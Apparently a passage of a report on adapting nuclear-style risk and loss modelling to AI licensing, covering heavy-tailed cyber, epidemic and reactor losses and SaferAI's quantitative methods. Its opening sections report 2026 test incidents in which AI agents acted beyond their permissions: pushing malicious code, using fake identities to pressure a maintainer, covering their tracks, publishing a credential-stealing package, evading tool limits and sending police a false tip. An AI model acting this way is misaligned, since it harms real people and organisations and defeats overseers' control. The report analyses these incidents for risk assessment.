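An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can submit a form, run a program or publish code without anyone approving each action. Other software may then install the code automatically, and staff at an institution may act on the form. The size of any harm depends on how many people and systems rely on what the agent changed, and on what those systems have permission to do.

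The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do.

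In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The other models together took such actions in one of 79 runs.

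In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, free software that anyone may use or propose changes to. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left accounts and instructions online, which agents in later runs found and used.

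The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

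Some of the test instructions were faulty and led the agents to believe that they could not solve the problem within its intended scope. This explains only part of what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI (2026) later examined how far the model's own failure to respect limits had contributed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications of the test, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's ability to say correctly that an action would cause harm is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid causing that harm.

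In a separate incident, a malicious package did run on other people's computers. Mythos 5 was taking a security test that its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, as Anthropic explained in its assessment. The model published the package on PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

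One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that the attack entered through the company's scanner. When the scanner ran the package, the code took login credentials and sent them to a collection point that the model had set up. The model then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, which kept the attack from spreading further.

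Most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, were less dramatic. Anthropic sorted them into four groups, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal.

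Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model used an online form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the same tip could have diverted the murder investigation if a detective had believed it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

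### The reactor calculation in AI terms

Every term in the reactor calculation has a plausible match in AI.

| Reactor term | What it describes | Closest match for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Radioactive material in the core or fuel pool | The model's capabilities |
| Release fraction | The share that escapes through the barriers | The share of harmful requests or actions that gets past the safeguards |
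| Transport | How wind carries and dilutes the release | How people repeat the output, or other software copies and runs it |
| Dose | Radiation absorbed by the body, weighted for its effects | What a person or system is exposed to, and how badly it affects them |

A reactor accident can release only as much iodine as the core contains, and any iodine that escapes leaves less to be released later. Using an AI model does not deplete its capability. The company that runs the model has a limited number of computers, which caps how much the model can produce in a day, and the company can also switch it off. But limiting output is a poor way to limit harm, since one short answer may be more dangerous than a million long ones. If the developer publishes the weights, total output is limited only by the computers available to everyone who can run the model.

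Capability is also harder to measure than radioactivity. An engineer can calculate a reactor's stock of iodine-131 from its power. Testers learn what a model can do by getting it to do it, so their results show only a minimum, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it. AISI switched off the filters to get closer to the maximum, and still did not anticipate how far the agents would go.

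A regulator could instead count everyone and everything that could be harmed, such as the people a disease could infect or the computers that install packages from PyPI. These numbers are finite, but for a widely used model they could approach the whole population or most of the economy, so a limit based on them would hardly distinguish one licence application from another.

The release fraction at first looks more promising, because a developer can measure how often harmful requests get through. In a reactor, however, the fraction applies to a fixed stock, whereas a safeguard's failure rate applies to however many attempts people make. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is:

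1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Attempts to get past a safeguard are not really independent. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and tell other people, and the safeguard's failure rate against that method may then be close to 100%. Unlike caesium particles held by a containment wall, an AI agent can also change its behaviour to get around a barrier. The agent in the AISI test responded to resistance by covering its tracks, and considered adopting a new identity to continue.

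The rate of nine runs in 43 from the AISI test cannot be used as the release fraction for Mythos 5 either. It came from one very difficult task, with internet access and without the usual filters, and AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. Reactor release fractions also depend on conditions, such as the pressure in the cooling system, but engineers can reproduce many of those conditions in a laboratory. A model, unlike fuel, may behave differently when it appears to be in a test.

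Transport differs the most. A plume thins out as it travels, but a message, a computer worm or a contagious disease can reproduce. If each case leads on average to R further cases, the expected total from one initial case is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), as long as R is less than 1

One case leads to a total of 10 cases when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A 10% increase in how readily people pass something on therefore multiplies the total by ten, while a 10% change in wind speed changes a calculated radiation dose by only about 10%. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the spread ends only when it runs out of new people or systems to reach or when somebody stops it.

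In practice, harm spreads less regularly than this. A single editor can give a story more readers than thousands of reposts, and tightly connected systems can react to one another within seconds. Chin gives the example of the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. One large sell order, and the automatic trading that followed it, wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value, a loss no one could have predicted from the size of the order alone. Prices then recovered, and the whole episode took less than half an hour.

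Harm from an AI model can fade, somewhat as radioactivity does, when people lose interest in a story or engineers repair the flaw that an attack depended on. But iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days whatever anyone does, and how fast AI harm fades depends on people's actions. The malicious package on PyPI lasted an hour because someone had built a system to find it. A developer applying for a licence could not promise that every repository in the world would catch such a package as quickly.

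The last step is the dose, and nobody has a unit like the sievert for reading a false article or running a malicious program. The 15 systems that ran the PyPI package had the same exposure, but a thief can do far more with credentials stolen from a company than with anything taken from an empty test machine. For biological and chemical weapons, the last step can involve an actual dose, which toxicologists or doctors may be able to estimate. But that estimate describes the weapon's effects, and the model's contribution came several human decisions earlier.

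Like a reactor's release fraction, the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards cannot exceed 100%. But to estimate the total harm, analysts would have to multiply that share by an unknown number of attempts, and the harm could vary widely from one attempt to the next. They can still quantify particular pathways by making assumptions about all the people along them.

### People and institutions as barriers

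The comparison so far may make AI sound more dangerous than the record suggests. Human decisions can enlarge a harm or stop it, and in the incidents of 2026 they mostly stopped it. A maintainer rejected malicious code, PyPI removed a package within about an hour, readers ignored most of the propaganda, and the Philadelphia police did not chase a fictitious murderer.

A person who wants to make a weapon has to get past the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring, suppliers, the practical difficulty of the work and the police. It helps that these barriers are varied, because a trick that fools a chatbot will not make a laboratory procedure work. Most people also have no wish to hurt anyone, so a capable model would have far fewer attackers than users. If a regulator ignored all this and assumed the worst use of every capability, the same standard would rule out a good chemistry library,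 since its books could also help someone make a weapon.

Unlike a containment building, people can also adapt. After a new kind of attack, software companies fix the flaw, editors become more suspicious and governments change the rules. AISI has tightened control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. If defenders use capable models too, they may find weaknesses before attackers do.

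These barriers are a good reason to expect far less harm than a model's capabilities alone would suggest, but they do not set a maximum. They vary from place to place, and many developed when an attack took a person hours of work. A volunteer who can review three suspicious proposals a week may not manage 300. The known incidents are also a biased sample. Those from security tests involved models without their usual safeguards, which probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. But investigators can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, which makes the barriers look more reliable than they are.

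Nuclear regulators have also had to decide how much to rely on people. When NRC staff calculated siting distances, they assumed that the containment would hold but that nobody would evacuate. They could require the operator to test the building for leaks, but they had no similar control over how residents would respond in an accident. An AI licensing agency could similarly inspect a developer's filters and monitoring, but it would have little authority over an unpaid software maintainer or a newspaper editor in another country, and it could not require either of them to be as careful the next year.

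## What changes when losses have no known upper limit

The phrase "no upper limit" covers three situations that call for different decisions. The loss may be infinite. It may be finite, but nobody knows how large it could get. Or it may have a known limit that is too high to help anyone decide.

An analyst who refuses to put a finite value on human extinction in effect treats it as an infinite loss, though hardly anyone thinks an AI model could cause one. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction counts the same as an even chance, and no benefit could justify either. A regulator who followed this rule would have to refuse every AI model and probably most biology laboratories.

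Many AI harms are finite, but their upper limit is unknown. A malicious program can infect only the computers that exist, but nobody knows how many would run it or what their owners would lose. Deaths have a known limit, the world's population of about 8 billion, but it is too high to be useful. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year, and a one-in-a-billion chance gives eight. Since the limit is the same in both cases, the licensing decision depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

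### Adding up rare events

Insurers often use a compound Poisson model to estimate losses from rare events. It treats both the number of events and the size of each one as matters of chance:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

X is the total loss over t years, n is the number of events in that time, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and the loss from each does not depend on how many occur. The expected total loss is λ × t × E[Z], where E[Z] is the average loss per event.

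Suppose a kind of disaster happens once every five years and costs $5 billion, both on average. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over a decade. Yet the chance of a decade with no such disaster is e^(−2), or about 14%, so ten years without one are only weak evidence of safety.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to AI catastrophes. The usual way to estimate λ is to divide the number of past events by the number of years, which gives zero for anything that has not happened. To avoid this, the paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined and those nobody has imagined, and proposes a routine for imagining more of them. An agency writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency combines their figures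 with estimates for observed events, publishes the result and starts again with a new scenario. Because the underwriters don't write the scenarios, they are free to decide that a frightening one is very unlikely.

Carpenter and colleagues' AI scenarios are modelled on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137 over Atlanta. In one of the AI scenarios, a terrorist uses a model to choose a nerve agent, makes five vials of it and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. An underwriter can estimate the deaths because the scenario specifies the number of vials and passengers, as the Atlanta scenario specifies the amount of caesium. If the terrorist spread a contagious disease instead, the number of passengers would no longer limit the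 deaths.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out anything nobody has imagined. They also note that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new flaw, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. An AI system working against its overseers might even avoid the scenarios the overseers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest adjusting the model for clustered and related events. A harder problem is that the model assumes a finite average loss per event, and the average can be infinite even if every loss is finite.

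### Why a cap can determine the expected loss

The Pareto distribution, which statisticians often use for very uneven losses, shows how this can happen. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, in whatever unit is convenient, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a). A smaller a makes very large losses less rare. If an analyst caps losses at c, counting anything larger as c, the expected loss for any a other than 1 is:

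1 + [c^(1−a) − 1] ÷ (1 − a)

| Cap | Expected loss when a = 0.8 | Chance of exceeding the cap when a = 0.8 | Expected loss when a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 1 in 251 | 2.94 |
| 1 million | 75.2 | 1 in 63,000 | 2.998 |
| 1 billion | 311.5 | 1 in 16 million | 2.9999 |

When a is 1.5, a loss is about 32 times less likely to exceed a threshold ten times as high. Each tenfold increase in the cap therefore adds only about a third as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the expected loss approaches 3. When a is 0.8, a loss is only 6.3 times less likely to exceed the higher threshold, so each tenfold increase adds about 1.6 times as much as the one before, and the expected loss grows without limit. Whenever a is 1 or less, the expected loss without a cap is infinite, even though every individual loss is finite.

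Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. When a is 0.8, raising the cap from a million to a billion quadruples the expected loss but affects only one event in 63,000. At one event a year, a thousand years of records would probably contain no loss above the lower cap. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes a similar point about pandemics, whose average toll is so far above the usual one that people almost never observe a toll that large. Past losses are therefore a poor guide to the cap. An analyst needs other evidence of how much could be lost, such as the amount of radioactive material in a reactor, which limits how much it can release.

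### Evidence from cyber losses

There have not been enough AI catastrophes to fit a curve to them. Cyberattacks and epidemics are the closest substitutes, because they are two of the main ways a model might contribute to a disaster.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values of *a* between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) estimated a slightly higher value, about 0.74, from more than 150 events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to pick out the events, each of which had hit at least two organisations. They assigned a loss of $2 billion to the largest event, a mass theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and extrapolated from it. The last column below is the loss divided by the average wait.

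| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

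Henderson and colleagues find these results encouraging, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion each. The comparison is fair for a $200 billion loss, but the last column is still rising at $2 trillion, and nothing in their curve implies a limit there. The estimates are also very uncertain. For the largest events, the standard deviation is several times the average wait. The researchers ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, because they lacked reliable figures for total losses. Two other curves, both with finite averages, fitted the data about as well.

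Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, is more sceptical of a coming cyber catastrophe. Johansmeyer collected loss estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Two of them, the SoBig and MyDoom outbreaks of 2003 and 2004, cost about $73 billion each and made up roughly 40% of the total, as expected of heavy-tailed losses. But 14 of the 24 had happened by the end of 2004, and later ones were mostly smaller. Johansmeyer concludes that even a much worse event would probably not be devastating, but admits that the underlying figures are poor. Many came from popular articles about the worst computer viruses, and the estimates for MyDoom ranged from $4 billion to $38.5 billion.

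### Epidemics and nuclear accidents

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their estimate corresponds to an a of about 0.62, which would make the average death toll infinite. They call it only "apparently" infinite, because a disease can't kill more people than exist. To account for this limit, they stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population, then 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. Even a limit as high as the world's population makes the average finite, though its value still depends on the curve chosen.

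The way diseases spread helps to explain such a heavy tail. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that an epidemic's growth rate can vary within a fairly narrow range while its death toll varies enormously. Suppose the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution, in which high values quickly become rare, with an average of m. After a time T, one case has become e^(rT) cases, and the chance of more than x cases is:

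P(r > ln x ÷ T) = x^(−1 ÷ (mT))

This is a Pareto distribution with a = 1 ÷ (mT). If growth continues long enough for mT to reach 1, the average becomes infinite. A computer worm that copied itself this way would give the same result.

Other researchers dispute how heavy the tail is for epidemics. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the same data almost as well, though it makes the most extreme epidemics less likely. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate of a is also uncertain. Two standard errors either side of it give a range of about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes both finite and infinite averages. More data might narrow the range, but *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can ever be sure a real set of losses has an infinite average.

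Nuclear accidents also have a heavy tail when measured by cost. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and found that Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost. For accidents after 1980, they estimated the tail exponent a at about 0.55. Their model gave an expected cost of about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the largest accident possible, $5.5 billion if the maximum was ten times larger, and an infinite cost if there was no maximum. They saw no sign of a maximum in the data, and suggested that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

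Some nuclear specialists object that old accidents are a poor guide to present plants because the industry corrects its mistakes after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of an accident did fall by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. They suggest that better safety measures may prevent moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones, although they stress that their estimates are very uncertain.

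Regulators can license reactors despite this heavy tail because the licensing tests limit radiation doses, not the cost of an accident.

### Losses that depend on shared software

Two software failures show why the size of a loss can be hard to predict. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. The attackers wanted to paralyse Ukraine and hid the program in software that Ukrainian companies used for tax reports. Multinational companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries also used the tax software, so NotPetya got into their networks and spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million and could not fill some orders for vaccines.

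Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced NotPetya's damage through supply chains. Eight large companies that it hit directly reported losses of about $1.8 billion, while their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much. Most of the customers' losses fell on firms with few alternative suppliers. The researchers found no significant effect on those customers' own customers. This is good evidence that losses can fade as they move through an economy, even if they grow at first.

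The other failure was accidental. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many affected companies ran critical services. Johansmeyer found estimates of the loss from $1 billion to $5.4 billion and settled on $1.7 billion.

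Nobody could have worked out either loss from the code alone. An analyst would also have needed to know which companies used the software, which of their customers had no other provider and how quickly everyone could repair their systems. This information is finite, but companies often change their software and suppliers and rarely publish the details.

In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling calls widespread reliance on the same software a "monoculture" and warns that one compromised AI algorithm could affect millions of users at once. If thousands of companies ran their agents on the same model, a single flaw could disrupt all of them. The developer would know its direct customers, but not everyone who depended on them.

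### Do bottlenecks provide a usable cap?

Critics of the most alarming forecasts argue that real events stop well short of the extremes that a statistical curve allows. The number of machines to infect is limited, a weapon takes time and materials to make, and people react when they see a disaster coming. For example, companies that NotPetya had not yet reached switched off their computers as news of it spread. Henderson and colleagues add that many forecasts of Covid infections were wrong because they left out how people would change their behaviour.

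Johansmeyer also argues in War on the Rocks that engineers can often undo a cyberattack much faster than crews can repair hurricane damage, because the attacked equipment is still intact. After a hurricane, crews may have to reach tens of thousands of damaged sites, some behind fallen trees and floodwater.

Eling quantified this kind of argument by modelling six extreme cyber events in the United States. The model calculates how lost output in one industry affects the others that rely on it, allowing for how quickly each recovers. Estimated losses ranged from $0.54 billion, for the failure of a large cloud provider, to $62.1 billion, or only 0.3% of the country's annual output, for a severe attack on hospitals. Eling also co-wrote the studies behind the estimates of a between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. The two results are compatible because each scenario limits the loss by assuming how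 much of an industry stops working and for how long, whereas a Pareto curve has no upper limit.

Depending on these assumptions, Eling's estimate for the hospital attack ranged from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, mostly because of uncertainty about the recovery. Johansmeyer cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion, more than 50 times Eling's highest figure, although that figure covers worldwide losses over five years. Johansmeyer finds such extrapolations hard to believe, given how little data supports them. If a is 0.74, raising the cap from $62 billion to $3.5 trillion would nearly triple the expected loss. A regulator could perhaps accept that increase if the rate of events and the value of a were well known.

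Bottlenecks can also fail together. A company can restore its computers quickly if its network works and its engineers are free, but an attack that disabled telecommunications across a country would slow every other repair. AI could weaken some bottlenecks and also speed up repairs, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Public reactions don't reliably limit losses either. People changed their behaviour during the Covid pandemic, and it still killed millions.

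The caps are good enough for some narrow decisions. The quantity of a nerve agent and the number of people nearby limit the deaths it can cause, and a company can count the machines that one piece of software can control. But a licence to release a general-purpose model would cover every use of it, including uses nobody has imagined, and the only certain cap on deaths from all those uses is the world's population.

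## Attempts to estimate AI consequences in numbers

Without a usable cap on the total harm from a general-purpose model, some researchers have tried to estimate the harm one scenario at a time. They pick a kind of attack, work out how much damage it does in a typical year without AI, and estimate how much AI would add.

Most AI companies' safety policies don't estimate consequences in numbers. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company may not release a model without specified safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is only one input to a risk calculation. To estimate harm from a score, an analyst also needs to know how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets would resist and how much damage a successful attack would do.

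### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the non-profit research group where most of that paper's authors work, published a method for this calculation in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, this gave 560 possible combinations, which the team cut to nine.
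2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
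6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert thinks plausible, multiplies the values together and repeats this many thousands of times.

The expected harm in a year is the number of attackers (A) times the attempts each one makes (T), the chance of success (P) and the average damage from a success (D):

H = A × T × P × D

An attack usually has several steps, so P is itself a product:

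P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

### The baseline for a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the nine cyber scenarios and published the full working for one. In that scenario, a group of about ten skilled criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

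Nobody keeps a register of such groups, so the team estimated their number from a rough total. They assumed that 700 criminal partners worked with the main suppliers of ransomware, and that about 200 of these were skilled ten-person groups. They then counted only the 40% that attack businesses of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

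The team had three estimates of the number of attempts per year: 150 based on a group's working hours, 350 based on records of past successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The estimate of 350 depended on an assumption that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished calculation is 6.4%. At that rate, the same records would imply about 550 attempts a year, above the top of the range.

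The success rate comes from nine steps.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Finding important files and systems | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other computers | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Gathering the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% |
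| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting files and disrupting work | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | |

No single step is harder than a coin toss, yet an attacker gets through all nine only about once in 16 attempts.

The team put the damage from a success at about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

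10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the team applied the criminals' estimated income to an assumed 3,000 people working with ransomware suppliers. This gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that the data company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figure of 3,000 comes from the same rough count as the ten groups.

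An outside expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews caught errors, the SaferAI team altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer and changed the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that an expert can spot a badly wrong number. However, reviewers who see a plausible number first may still keep their own estimates too close to it.

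### Adding AI to the estimate

The team considered 24 cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest competitors took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways and combined the rankings.

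No data connect a score on either test to the number of ransomware attacks, so the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to judge the link, and nine agreed. Each expert imagined that criminals had unrestricted use of a model that could solve a particular task and everything easier, but nothing harder. The expert then gave a best guess for one quantity in the calculation, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert did this for ten quantities, with five tasks for each, making 50 sets of estimates. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop, and then all of them estimated again.

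This took so much time that the team used human experts for only one scenario, the ransomware attack described above. The team also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions for all nine scenarios, playing five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The detailed figures for the ransomware attack come from the simulated experts. In the table below, "2025 AI" means the best benchmark results as of October 2025 (about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench). "Saturated" means a model that can reliably do every task on both benchmarks.

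| | Baseline | 2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of the most likely values | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

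Multiplying the most likely values, as the team did for the baseline, puts the harm with 2025 AI at about 2.5 times the baseline. Most of that increase comes from the success rate. The simulation's most likely total for 2025 AI, about $103 million, is not comparable to the baseline, although the two are almost identical. The baseline is a product of most likely values, and the most common result of a lopsided simulation can be far below the product of its most likely inputs.

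The ranges are more informative than any of these single figures. For 2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and that range covers only uncertainty about average annual harm. Actual harm would also vary from year to year.

Even that range may be too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans also had trouble with the task. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

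Estimated harm was higher with 2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for email fraud by amateurs. It fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average.

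Some links between the benchmarks and the quantities are weak. The team linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a criminal could encrypt files, but they conceded that neither benchmark really suits a ransom negotiation. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, which email fraud depends on. The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI models have also improved greatly since October 2025, so the saturated column, which then described a future model, may now be closer to the present than the 2025 column.

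### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses one for its calculations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such a network to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous.

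Several company policies refer to "meaningful" or "material" uplift without saying how much that is. The AI company Magic is more specific. A model meets one of its thresholds if it makes finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. But knowing that costs would fall tenfold isn't enough to estimate how many more attacks there would be or how much harm they would do.

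An example with invented numbers shows how a network could help. Analysts believe there is a 30% chance that a new model can run a convincing fraud campaign on its own. If it can, they expect a 20% chance that losses will exceed an agreed amount, and if it can't, a 5% chance. The overall chance is:

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Testers then try the model on a realistic exercise, and it passes. If a model with the ability would pass 80% of the time and a model without it 20% of the time, the chance that this model has the ability rises to:

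(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 63%

The chance of exceeding the agreed loss also rises, to about 14.5%. If the limit were 10%, this one test result would have pushed the model over it. The analysts could also add a factor that lowers the chance, such as better email filters, and see whether it fell back below the limit. Jackson and colleagues worked through phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, but did not propose a definitive threshold.

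In September 2026, several developers of these methods published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a joint review of the field that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It explains that SaferAI's method follows particular attacks in detail, whereas the threshold method puts more weight on how causes across the whole system affect one another, including the strength of defences. This broader scope requires many probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs a table of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

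### Broad bands for a wider range of harms

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks accidents into sequences of events and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was its first large-scale use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why PRA needs changes for AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. The paper compares this to a traditional risk assessor having to analyse a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

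Their framework, called PRA for AI, starts with the features of a system instead of a list of well-known attacks. Assessors consider what the system can do, which subjects it knows about, which tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. For the likelihood of each scenario, the framework suggests this formula:

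P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

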